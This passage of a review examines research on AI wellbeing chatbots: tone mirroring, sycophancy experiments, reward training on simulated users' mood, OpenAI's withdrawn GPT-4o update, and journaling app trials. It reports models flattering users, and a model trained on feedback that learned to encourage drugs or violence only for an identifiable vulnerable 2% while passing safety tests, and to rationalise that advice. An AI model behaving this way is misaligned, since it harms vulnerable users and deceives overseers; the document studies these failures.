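In conversations on negative topics, the user's tone rose by 0.94 points per exchange. On positive topics it fell by 0.37 points, while the chatbot's tone barely changed. Heffner and colleagues conclude that users gradually adopted the chatbot's positive tone on negative topics. As in the GenAI-DBT trial, the order of the conversation may explain part of the change, because the instructions told users to start with something painful or pleasant. Journal writers didn't write a second message, so they can't serve as a comparison for these changes.

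### The "sentiment prediction error" model

To explain the happiness ratings, Heffner and colleagues borrowed an idea from gambling experiments, where people's happiness depends on whether they win more or less than they expected. They treated the tone of a user's messages as the winnings. A sentiment prediction error is the difference between the tone of a message and the tone the user was supposedly expecting. The general formula is:

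happiness ~ Σ βᵢ × sPEᵢ

Here sPEᵢ is the prediction error for message *i*, and βᵢ is the weight of that message. For the first message, the expected tone is 5, the middle of the scale. For every later message, it is the tone of the first message. The researchers averaged the errors for all messages between the first and the last, which left three weights:

happiness = baseline + 2.20 × first error + 0.55 × middle error + 0.97 × last error

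Suppose a user's first message has a tone of 2, the middle messages average 4 and the last has a tone of 6. The errors are −3, +2 and +4, so the model predicts happiness 1.6 points below the baseline. If the user's tone had stayed at 2 throughout, the prediction would be 6.6 points below. The rise in tone therefore adds about five points out of 100 to the prediction. The weight for the middle messages could be due to chance.

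The model fits the data, but this isn't evidence that expectations matter. Nobody asked the users what they expected, and the expected tones cancel out of the formula. Writing each error as a difference between two tones and collecting the terms gives:

happiness = (baseline − 11) + 0.68 × first tone + 0.55 × middle tone + 0.97 × last tone

This version makes the same predictions without including expectations. It means only that people who wrote more positively, especially at the end, tended to be happier. The predictions are also imprecise. They were typically off by about 23 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 24 for a version that weighted every message equally. When the researchers applied the model to the journal writers, its predictions had a 0.47 correlation with their average happiness, slightly stronger than the one Hur and colleagues found between tone and baseline mood.

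### Does the feedback loop run away?

If a chatbot mirrors its user and the user mirrors the chatbot, a small change in tone could in principle grow with every message. Heffner and colleagues estimated how strongly each side's tone depended on the previous turn, where a turn is one message from each side:

- user's tone = constant + 0.21 × user's previous tone + 0.35 × chatbot's previous tone
- chatbot's tone = constant + 0.18 × chatbot's previous tone + 0.35 × user's previous tone

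With these numbers, changes in tone fade. If both sides are one point more positive than usual, the formulas predict that the user will be 0.56 points above normal on the next turn and the chatbot 0.53. In the long run, each turn keeps about 55% of the change (the larger eigenvalue of the two equations is about 0.55), so about 16% is left after three turns.

However, a chatbot with a positivity bias lifts the tone more than once. The table shows how far the user's tone would rise if the chatbot became more positive in different ways.

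| User's message after the change | One reply is a point more positive | Every reply gets an extra one-point push | The chatbot's tone stays exactly one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Second | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.42 |
| Third | +0.08 | +0.57 | +0.44 |
| Fourth | +0.04 | +0.61 | +0.44 |
| Eventually | 0 | +0.67 | +0.44 |

The repeated push has a larger effect because the chatbot also mirrors the more positive user, which eventually raises its own tone by about 1.5 points. In both cases the user's tone settles at a new level. It would keep climbing only if each side's influence on the other exceeded about 0.80, more than twice the estimate. The 0.80 threshold is the square root of (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.18).

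The calculation assumes that both sides respond to the previous turn, but in a real chat the chatbot answers the message the user has just sent. If the chatbot's 0.35 describes that response, changes fade faster, to about 8% after three turns, but the final levels and the threshold for runaway growth stay the same.

More seriously, the coefficients may not measure influence at all, because the researchers didn't randomly vary the tone of the chatbot's replies. When a conversation is about a milder event, both sides write more positively throughout, which can look like influence in a model of this kind. Both sides may also write more calmly as a conversation winds down. The coefficients are also averages. The chatbot's previous tone explained more of the user's tone on negative topics than on positive ones, so people in distress may be more responsive to the chatbot than the averages suggest.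 The conversations averaged fewer than four exchanges, so they can't show what happens over months of use.

Even if chatbots lift people's tone, Heffner and colleagues worry that steering a conversation towards positive content could distract people from deeper therapeutic work.

### Replies that take the user's side

A comforting reply can also be wrong. For example, someone who has treated a friend badly may feel better and never apologise if a chatbot approves of what they did. This concern motivates research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or useful.

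In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 LLMs descriptions of conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the LLMs sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two chatbots over eight turns. The researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and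 Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

People whose chatbot approved were more convinced that they had been right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations and by 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour, by 0.49 points in the live conversations and by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined conflicts. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after approving ones.

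Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that trained its model on such ratings could make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies in one experiment. A warm, informal style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Whether the reply took the user's side did affect both. A sentiment score would therefore be a poor test for sycophancy, since a chatbot can disagree kindly or approve of bad behaviour in neutral language.

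The experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from each. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. A chatbot told to find fault may make people apologise for things that weren't their fault. Reddit readers had judged the person to be wrong in the imagined conflicts, but nobody established who was to blame in the real ones, so being less willing to apologise there isn't necessarily worse judgement.

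Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot, using a second LLM request to remove validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so this doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues' result, but it suggests that their disapproving chatbot may account for much of the difference they found.

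The sycophantic chatbot had other effects, even compared with the neutral one. In another of the experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots and then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). The second result could be good for users of a wellbeing app if it means they have stopped brooding, or bad if they miss a conversation with someone who knows them.

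### Do people prefer agreement, and can they resist it?

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

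People showed a similar preference when discussing politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, who preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Agreement made their views more extreme and more certain, and disagreement did the reverse. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. One-sided facts drove the change in views, while validation drove the enjoyment, so an app might be able to offer validation without the one-sided facts.

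These choices may reflect a dislike of being opposed more than a wish for flattery. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small experiment, found average trust of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. A wellbeing app might therefore be able to offer another point of view without losing users' trust, as long as it doesn't argue with them.

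People can recognise strong sycophancy when researchers ask about it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than those designed not to be (*d* = 2.32). But recognising it may not protect people much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

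The warning slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again. It had no clear effect on how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The results don't rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in feeling right. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

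### When the comparison is no chatbot at all

Most of these experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without any. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group with no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one told to be more sycophantic.

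The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than when people decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

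This is probably because even a one-sided chatbot mentioned things people hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. The more sycophantic version reduced the benefit, but it didn't make people disagree more than deciding alone did. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

This is good evidence against the idea that any sycophantic advice makes judgement worse, but it is less informative about wellbeing apps. A person deciding how to invest has little self-image at stake, while someone writing about a fight with their sister may badly want to hear that they were right. In the second case, the chatbot also has only one side of the story. An experiment that compared a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one and no chatbot on real conflicts, using the same questions about rightness and repair,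 would show how far the result extends.

### Equal relief, different lessons

*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) reports the experiment closest to what a wellbeing app does. In Guangzhou, China, 380 adults recalled a recent upsetting event and discussed it with a chatbot for three turns. Wang randomly assigned them to one of two versions, both warm. One version helped people name the emotion, look at the event differently and choose their own next step. The other soothed them, emphasised that it would always be available and encouraged them to come back for comfort.

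Both groups felt much better afterwards, with no significant difference between them. A few minutes later, participants read about another upsetting situation and had to deal with it without the chatbot. Those who had practised coping recovered slightly better, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. They also wrote somewhat better coping plans, by 0.35 points out of 12, according to raters who didn't know which chatbot each person had used. The reassured group reported a stronger need for the AI (by 1.01 points out of seven) and a stronger intention to rely on it (by 0.63).

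An app that measured only relief, as Heffner and colleagues measured only immediate happiness, would have rated the two chatbots as equally good. The differences between them need a cautious reading. The raters gave points for reinterpreting the situation and planning a workable step, which were the skills one group had just practised. The reassuring chatbot had instructions to invite people back, so the invitation, rather than the reassurance, may explain part of the difference in reliance. Wang, the study's only author, kept the analysis plan as an internal record instead of registering it publicly. Wang also stresses that intentions after three turns aren't emotional dependence, which would take repeated use to develop.

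## Theory and simulation: what happens when good feeling is the target

The chatbots in the Guangzhou experiment followed instructions written by a researcher. A company could instead train a chatbot by rewarding it when users feel better, so that it learns which replies have that effect. Reinforcement means making a behaviour more likely by rewarding it, but people use the word for several different things that a wellbeing app can do.

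### Rewarding users, choosing memories, training models

When an app praises a grateful entry, counts a streak of daily entries or awards a badge, it reinforces the user's behaviour without changing the model. A streak rewards people for writing every day, whether or not it helps them, and praise for gratitude may teach them to write gratefully when they don't feel grateful.

An app can also choose what the user sees again. If it shows happy memories more often than sad ones, or repeats prompts that got cheerful answers, later entries will probably become more positive even if nobody rewards the user or retrains the model. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers could train a chatbot's memory search on human preferences, and that it might then recall a user's past as selectively as people do.

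Training by reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes a reply, the reply receives a number called the reward, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make replies with high rewards more likely. A single app could use a streak to keep the user writing, use chosen memories to set the subject, and treat the resulting cheerful entries as evidence that the model's replies work.

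### Training a model on a simulated user's mood

Training takes thousands of conversations, and testing half-trained chatbots on people in distress would be slow and risky. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), used simulated users instead. An LLM plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as to get advice or to be listened to. The simulated person also has an emotion score from 0 to 100.

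After each reply from the chatbot, the LLM works out what the chatbot meant, whether this fits the hidden wish and how the character would react. It then moves the emotion score up or down by as much as 10 points and writes the character's next message to match. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to zero. The chatbot's reward is:

reward = final emotion score / 100

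A conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8, and nothing that happens after the last turn counts.

The word "verifiable" comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right. Here, someone can read the LLM's reasoning for each change in the score, but nothing checks whether a real person would have felt that way. The LLM's instructions define the score as how much the character enjoys the conversation and takes part in it, so it doesn't measure mood alone.

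Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: average final score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support: conversations reaching the top score | 2% | 42% |
| Emotional support: conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
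| Everyday chat: average final score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The model became far better at pleasing simulated users and lost little elsewhere. Its score came close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model on this test in June 2025. As training went on, it used more praise and empathy but still rarely gave advice.

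This isn't necessarily flattery, because in half of the training scenarios the simulated user wanted advice, self-reflection or an analysis of what had happened, and comfort alone would not have provided that. But in about a quarter (123 of 500), the user wanted praise or to hear that they were not at fault. The standard simulated users also tended to respond well to general encouragement unrelated to what they wanted.

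Wang and colleagues also built stricter simulated users, who accepted 33% of the chatbot's attempts at support instead of 52%. Models trained on the stricter users did worse, even when tested on them. For the version that reasons before replying, the score was 44.7, compared with 59.6 after training on the original users. This is probably because a model that almost never succeeds early in training has little to learn from. Developers therefore have a reason to train on users who are easy to please, even though flattery also works easily on them.

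*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves on RLVER with reward criteria that change during a conversation, so the best reply to the first message can differ from the best reply to the eighth. It also warns that such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive.

### Rewarding the better of several replies

RLVER's reward depends partly on the user's problem, since someone in a terrible situation may end with a low score however good the replies were. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, compared replies to the same message instead. Their chatbot books hotels, restaurants and the like, so it isn't a wellbeing app. At each turn it drafts several replies, and a simulated user reacts to each one. A positive reaction counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative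 one as −1. The "emotion advantage" of a reply is:

emotion advantage = (its score − average score of all the drafts) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a user is angry, and three drafts score −1 while the fourth scores 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth draft has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Training therefore strongly favors the fourth draft, even though it only calmed the user down. If all the drafts get the same reaction, the researchers discard them.

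The emotion advantage doesn't account for anything after the user's next message, whereas RLVER gives its reward at the end of the conversation. To compensate, Feng and colleagues added a second reward for completing the user's task. Without it, training raised the simulated users' sentiment from 0.34 to 0.40 on a scale from −1 to +1, but task success fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. With both rewards, sentiment was 0.35 and task success rose to 58.0%. A second model didn't show the same loss when trained on sentiment alone, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

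A wellbeing app has no software check on whether a conversation helped, unlike a booking chatbot, where software can check whether the booking went through.

### What simulated users cannot show

In RLVER, the same LLM normally played the users in training and in testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that LLM rewards. Wang and colleagues report that the scores agree well with an established questionnaire about relationship quality. This agreement supports using the scores to measure empathy in a conversation, but it doesn't show that the scores are related to anyone's later symptoms.

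A simulated user exists only during the conversation, so a simulation can't show whether a person later sleeps badly, makes up with a friend, or gets bored and deletes the app. Simulated users' wishes are also tidier than real people's, because someone had to write them down. Their messages may differ too. When Feng and colleagues paid people to try their booking chatbot, the people wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users had. Simulations can still show what a given reward does to a model, but not how many real people react the way the designers assumed.

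### Why such a reward can go wrong

The argument against training on good feeling has four premises.

1. **The score is a proxy.** The developer wants people to recover, but can measure only how they write, how they rate a reply or how they feel that day.
2. **A reply can raise the score without helping.** It can flatter the user or avoid a painful subject. It can also change how people write, as GenAI-DBT seems to have done when its users' text became much more positive and their mood hardly moved.
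3. **Short-term relief can differ from recovery.** Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a chatbot with a therapist, who doesn't accept every story a client brings. Facing a problem often feels worse at first than putting it off.
4. **Training favours whatever earns the reward.** The software that adjusts the model has no information about why a reply scored well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how stronger training selects replies from further into the extreme of the reward, where a flaw in the reward matters most.

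If all four are true, training can produce replies that score well but leave people no better off or make them worse. Dohnány and colleagues call this "proxy failure" and compare it to judging scientists by their citation counts.

An invented example shows how it could happen. A user has left a letter from the tax office unopened for two weeks and feels sick at the sight of it. Their mood is 40 out of 100. The app could sympathise and suggest leaving the letter unopened tonight, or it could sympathise and ask whether a friend could sit with them while they open it. Suppose the app gives the same kind of reply whenever the letter comes up, and a penalty grows until the user opens it.

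| | Soothing reply | Reply that prompts action |
|---|---|---|
| Mood that evening | 65 | 50 |
| Reward based on that mood (as in RLVER) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Emotion advantage, if the reactions are positive and neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Mood after a month | 35 | 60 |

Both methods would train the model to soothe. For a different user, exhausted at two in the morning, the best advice might be to leave the letter until tomorrow. The premises show that a reward can fail. The harm depends on how often the most pleasant reply differs from the most helpful one. If they are usually the same, a model trained on mood could still do more good than harm.

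### Models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users like responses that are bad for them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

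That result follows fairly directly from the set-up, since every user rewarded encouragement. The researchers then changed the users so that only 2% rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A developer could easily miss this, because a test with 100 typical users would include only about two from the vulnerable group. The 2% model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A wellbeing app with a long memory has far more information about what each user wants to hear than these simulated profiles provide.

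Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful replies. They also had another LLM remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the therapy model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In a booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

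When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, that reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A model's explanation is therefore a poor check on whether its advice is sound.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users, so the 2% is an assumption. They argue that some real people will give such ratings, which seems likely given that participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred chatbots that took their side. But many more people want to hear that they were right in an argument than want encouragement to take drugs, and the simulation doesn't show how far real ratings would push a model.

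### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on real ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

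The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and the ratings were probably one cause among several. The chatbot's memory of users may also have made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

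OpenAI's checks before release failed in much the way the proxy argument predicts. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well. It had no test for sycophancy then, and has since promised to add one and to let such problems block a release.

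OpenAI noticed within days, probably because the flattery was so widespread. If the model had flattered only a small group, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, far fewer people could have complained.

### Other things to reward

The obvious remedy is to reward results that come later. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode that users can choose, trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. It would measure such things as regret and progress towards the user's own goals. In the example of the unopened letter, a developer could mix the two moods:

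reward = (1 − *w*) × mood that evening / 100 + *w* × mood after a month / 100

The soothing reply then scores 0.65 − 0.30*w*, and the reply that prompts action scores 0.50 + 0.10*w*. The second score is higher only if *w* is above 0.375, so a small weight on the later result would not change which reply scores higher.

The harder problem is working out which replies helped. Someone who has 30 conversations in a month, with eight replies in each, gets 240 replies and perhaps one PHQ-9 score at the end. That score also depends on work, family and natural recovery. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that training tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and easy to measure. A company could avoid the problem by randomly giving users one of two finished models and comparing their symptoms a month later. This would show which model to keep, though not which of its replies were good.

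Clinicians could also set limits that no reward can override, such as a ban on telling people to stop their medication. Such rules work best for replies that are plainly wrong. Telling someone to leave a letter for tonight would not break such a rule, and the filters in Williams and colleagues' simulation worked least well on subtle cases.

*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a limit on mirroring, which would lower the reward when the tone of a reply is too similar to the user's:

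reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

A similarity of 0.8 would incur a penalty of 0.05, and anything below 0.3 would incur none. The proposal is theoretical and probably penalizes the wrong thing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, taking the user's side caused the harm, and a warm style had no detectable effect. A chatbot could approve of a bad decision in a neutral tone without a penalty, but might be penalized for replying sadly to a bereaved person.

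Another option is to reward action outside the app, such as opening the letter or calling the friend. These actions are a wellbeing app's closest equivalent to a completed booking, and adding that kind of reward worked well for Feng and colleagues. But the app would usually have to rely on users to report what they did, and a model rewarded for action might push people who need rest. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether to have a coach who challenges them, and let them overrule the coach. This protects users' freedom, but those who most need a challenge may never choose one.

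### When chatbot and user confirm each other's beliefs

Approval can also affect what people believe. Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's false beliefs. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, the user writes back with more certainty, and the chatbot's next reply draws on those more certain messages. They compare this to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, and expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or prone to psychosis.

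A simulation tested the idea by having GPT-4o-mini play both sides of 300 conversations. Each began with a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and the chatbots ranged from inquisitive to openly reinforcing paranoia. On a ten-point scale, a one-point rise in the user's paranoia predicted a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's next message, and a one-point rise in the chatbot's paranoia predicted a 0.37-point rise in the user's. So the model does adapt to paranoia, but the experiment is weak evidence of how real people respond, because the same model also played the users and rated the messages, and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia.

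*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, in which a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without it, because a chatbot has no psychosis. Dohnány and colleagues say they use words like "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand, and the feedback loop they describe doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a perfectly logical user would be safe from delusional spiraling. The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim that is true. In each round, the user voices a view on the claim, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's view, making it up if necessary.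 The user then updates their belief correctly, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so the user becomes 99% sure of the false view once the reports for it outnumber those against it by twelve. This almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the simulations with one that was always sycophantic. When one reply in ten was sycophantic, it still happened significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

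Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the problem but didn't end it. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so when the chatbot can choose between two, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one does. A chatbot that reports only true evidence can therefore support a mistaken user in nearly two thirds of rounds. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic also did much better, but when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they were still at more risk than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became obvious enough for them to discount it.

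*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the user's opinion as having two stable positions, one of them delusional. The effect of a small push fades, but a large enough push can move the user to the other position, where they stay. In the equations fitted to Heffner and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, any one-off change in tone fades.

The users in Chandra and colleagues' model hear only from the chatbot, so the model can't predict how many real people would be misled. A friend who disagrees would supply evidence that the chatbot hadn't selected. An AI journal may still resemble the model's truthful but sycophantic chatbot. If a user writes that their sister has never respected them, the app could show them five old entries about quarrels and none about the good dinners. Every entry would be genuine, and the user would have good reason to feel more certain.

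## Field trials of journaling and wellbeing apps

In a field trial, people use a journal or an app in their daily lives for weeks, and researchers measure how they feel before and after. Unlike studies of simulated users or single conversations, these trials can show whether constructive content helps real users. Most trials recruited students or other adults without a diagnosis. These people often feel fairly well to begin with, so any benefit is likely to be small, and the choice of comparison group matters a great deal.

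### Journaling without AI

Expressive writing, the best-known journaling method, is almost the opposite of a gratitude prompt. *Research on Expressive Writing in Psychology* describes the original experiment, published in 1986, in which 46 students wrote for 15 minutes on each of four days. One group wrote about trivial topics, while the others wrote about the facts of a traumatic event, their feelings about it, or both. Those who wrote about both made fewer visits to the health centre over the next six months.

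Later studies have often failed to repeat this success. *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress* summarises the meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The largest meta-analysis found that expressive writing reduced depression, anxiety and distress, but several others found little or no benefit. The effect may also depend on the symptom. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a review, found that the benefits were most consistent for depressive and post-traumatic symptoms and weaker for anxiety.

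Other journaling methods have people write about pleasant things. In *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*, Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 51 studies of seven such techniques, including writing about gratitude, good experiences or one's best possible self. They did the review because the studies varied so much in method and outcome that it was unclear which benefits were reliable. In *Online Positive Affect Journaling in the Improvement of Mental Distress and Well-Being*, Smyth, Johnson and colleagues (2018) tested 12 weeks of positive journaling with 70 medical patients and reported less distress and better wellbeing. All the patients had raised anxiety, so they had more room to improve than most users of a wellbeing app.

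The trial most similar to those of AI apps tested a printed diary. Lorenz, Algner and Binder (2022), in *A Positive Psychology Resource for Students?*, randomly assigned 157 students to a waitlist or to four weeks with the 6 Minutes Diary, which combines gratitude, goal-setting and self-affirmation exercises. The diary group reported less stress and negative emotion than the waitlist group, and more resilience and confidence in their abilities. Since a book that gives everyone the same exercises can produce better results than a waitlist, a similar result for an AI app doesn't show that its AI helps.

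### The Flourish trial

Flourish is a phone app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. A session starts with a short mood check and a conversation, after which Sunnie suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, listing three good things, paying someone a compliment or walking in nature. Users earn badges and extend a streak by completing chats, activities or journal entries. A weekly report summarises their mood trends and gives them something to discuss with Sunnie. The app also adjusts Sunnie's style based on users' ratings of past conversations.

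The constructive content in Flourish depends on what has happened to the user. Sunnie encourages users to savour good events, but when something has gone wrong it may suggest expressive writing, a different way of looking at the problem or asking someone for help.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the Flourish app with 486 students at two US universities and a community college in autumn 2024. The researchers randomly assigned some students to a waitlist and told the rest to use the app at least two days a week. Everyone received course credit for answering surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks. About 72% answered the last survey, and the rate was similar in both groups.

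At week six, positive affect (how calm, cheerful and energetic students felt) averaged 19.4 in the Flourish group and 17.2 in the waitlist group, on a scale from 0 to 36 (*d* = 0.33). But the Flourish group had started almost half a point higher, and most of the remaining gap arose because the waitlist group's scores fell. The table gives the change in each group's average from the start to week six. These changes are approximate because some students missed the last survey.

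| Outcome (range of scores) | Change on the waitlist | Change with Flourish | Difference between the changes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | −1.27 | +0.45 | 0.26 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −1.74 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Resilience (6–30) | −0.31 | +0.64 | 0.21 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.07 | +0.47 | 0.19 |
| Loneliness (3–9, lower is better) | −0.20 | −0.48 | 0.17 |
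| Flourishing, a broad wellbeing scale (8–56) | −0.63 | +0.33 | 0.15 |
| Negative affect (0–36, lower is better) | −0.50 | −0.55 | 0.01 |

Cachia and colleagues use "buffering" to describe the app group staying level while the waitlist group declines. This is a reasonable aim in a term full of exams and deadlines. They suspect that loneliness and belonging improved because the app encourages people to do things with others, but they didn't test this.

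The evidence for each gain is modest. For the first six outcomes in the table, the *p* values for a growing difference between the groups are between .02 and .05. A strict correction for testing eight outcomes (the seven in the table and closeness to the university) would require a value below about .006. None of the six would meet that threshold, although the direct comparison of positive affect at week six would (*p* = .002).

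Negative affect, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Cachia and colleagues point to the healthy sample and light use of the app, about 5 to 20 minutes a week. These may be part of the reason, but the students in the diary trial weren't patients either, and their negative emotions decreased.

It is also unclear how much students used Flourish. They reported an average of 3.49 days a week, but their reports for the three two-week periods add up to about 16 days, or 2.6 days a week. Only 43% met the two-day minimum in every period. To protect privacy, the researchers asked students to copy the figures from the app's activity log instead of collecting usage records from the company's servers.

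Three of the six authors have financial ties to the app. Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, which makes the app, and sit on the company's board. De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

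Those data can't show how Flourish would have compared with a better control group. As in any waitlist trial, some of the gain may come from feeling supported or wanting to please the researchers, which Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. A waitlist trial also can't show whether the gains came from the conversations, the activities, the badges or simply stopping twice a week to think about one's mood. When asked what using Flourish was like, 22% of students credited the chatbot with some benefit, 8% the activities and 1% the weekly report. People often can't tell what helped them, but these answers give little reason to think that the report mattered.

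### Resonance: the same journal with and without AI

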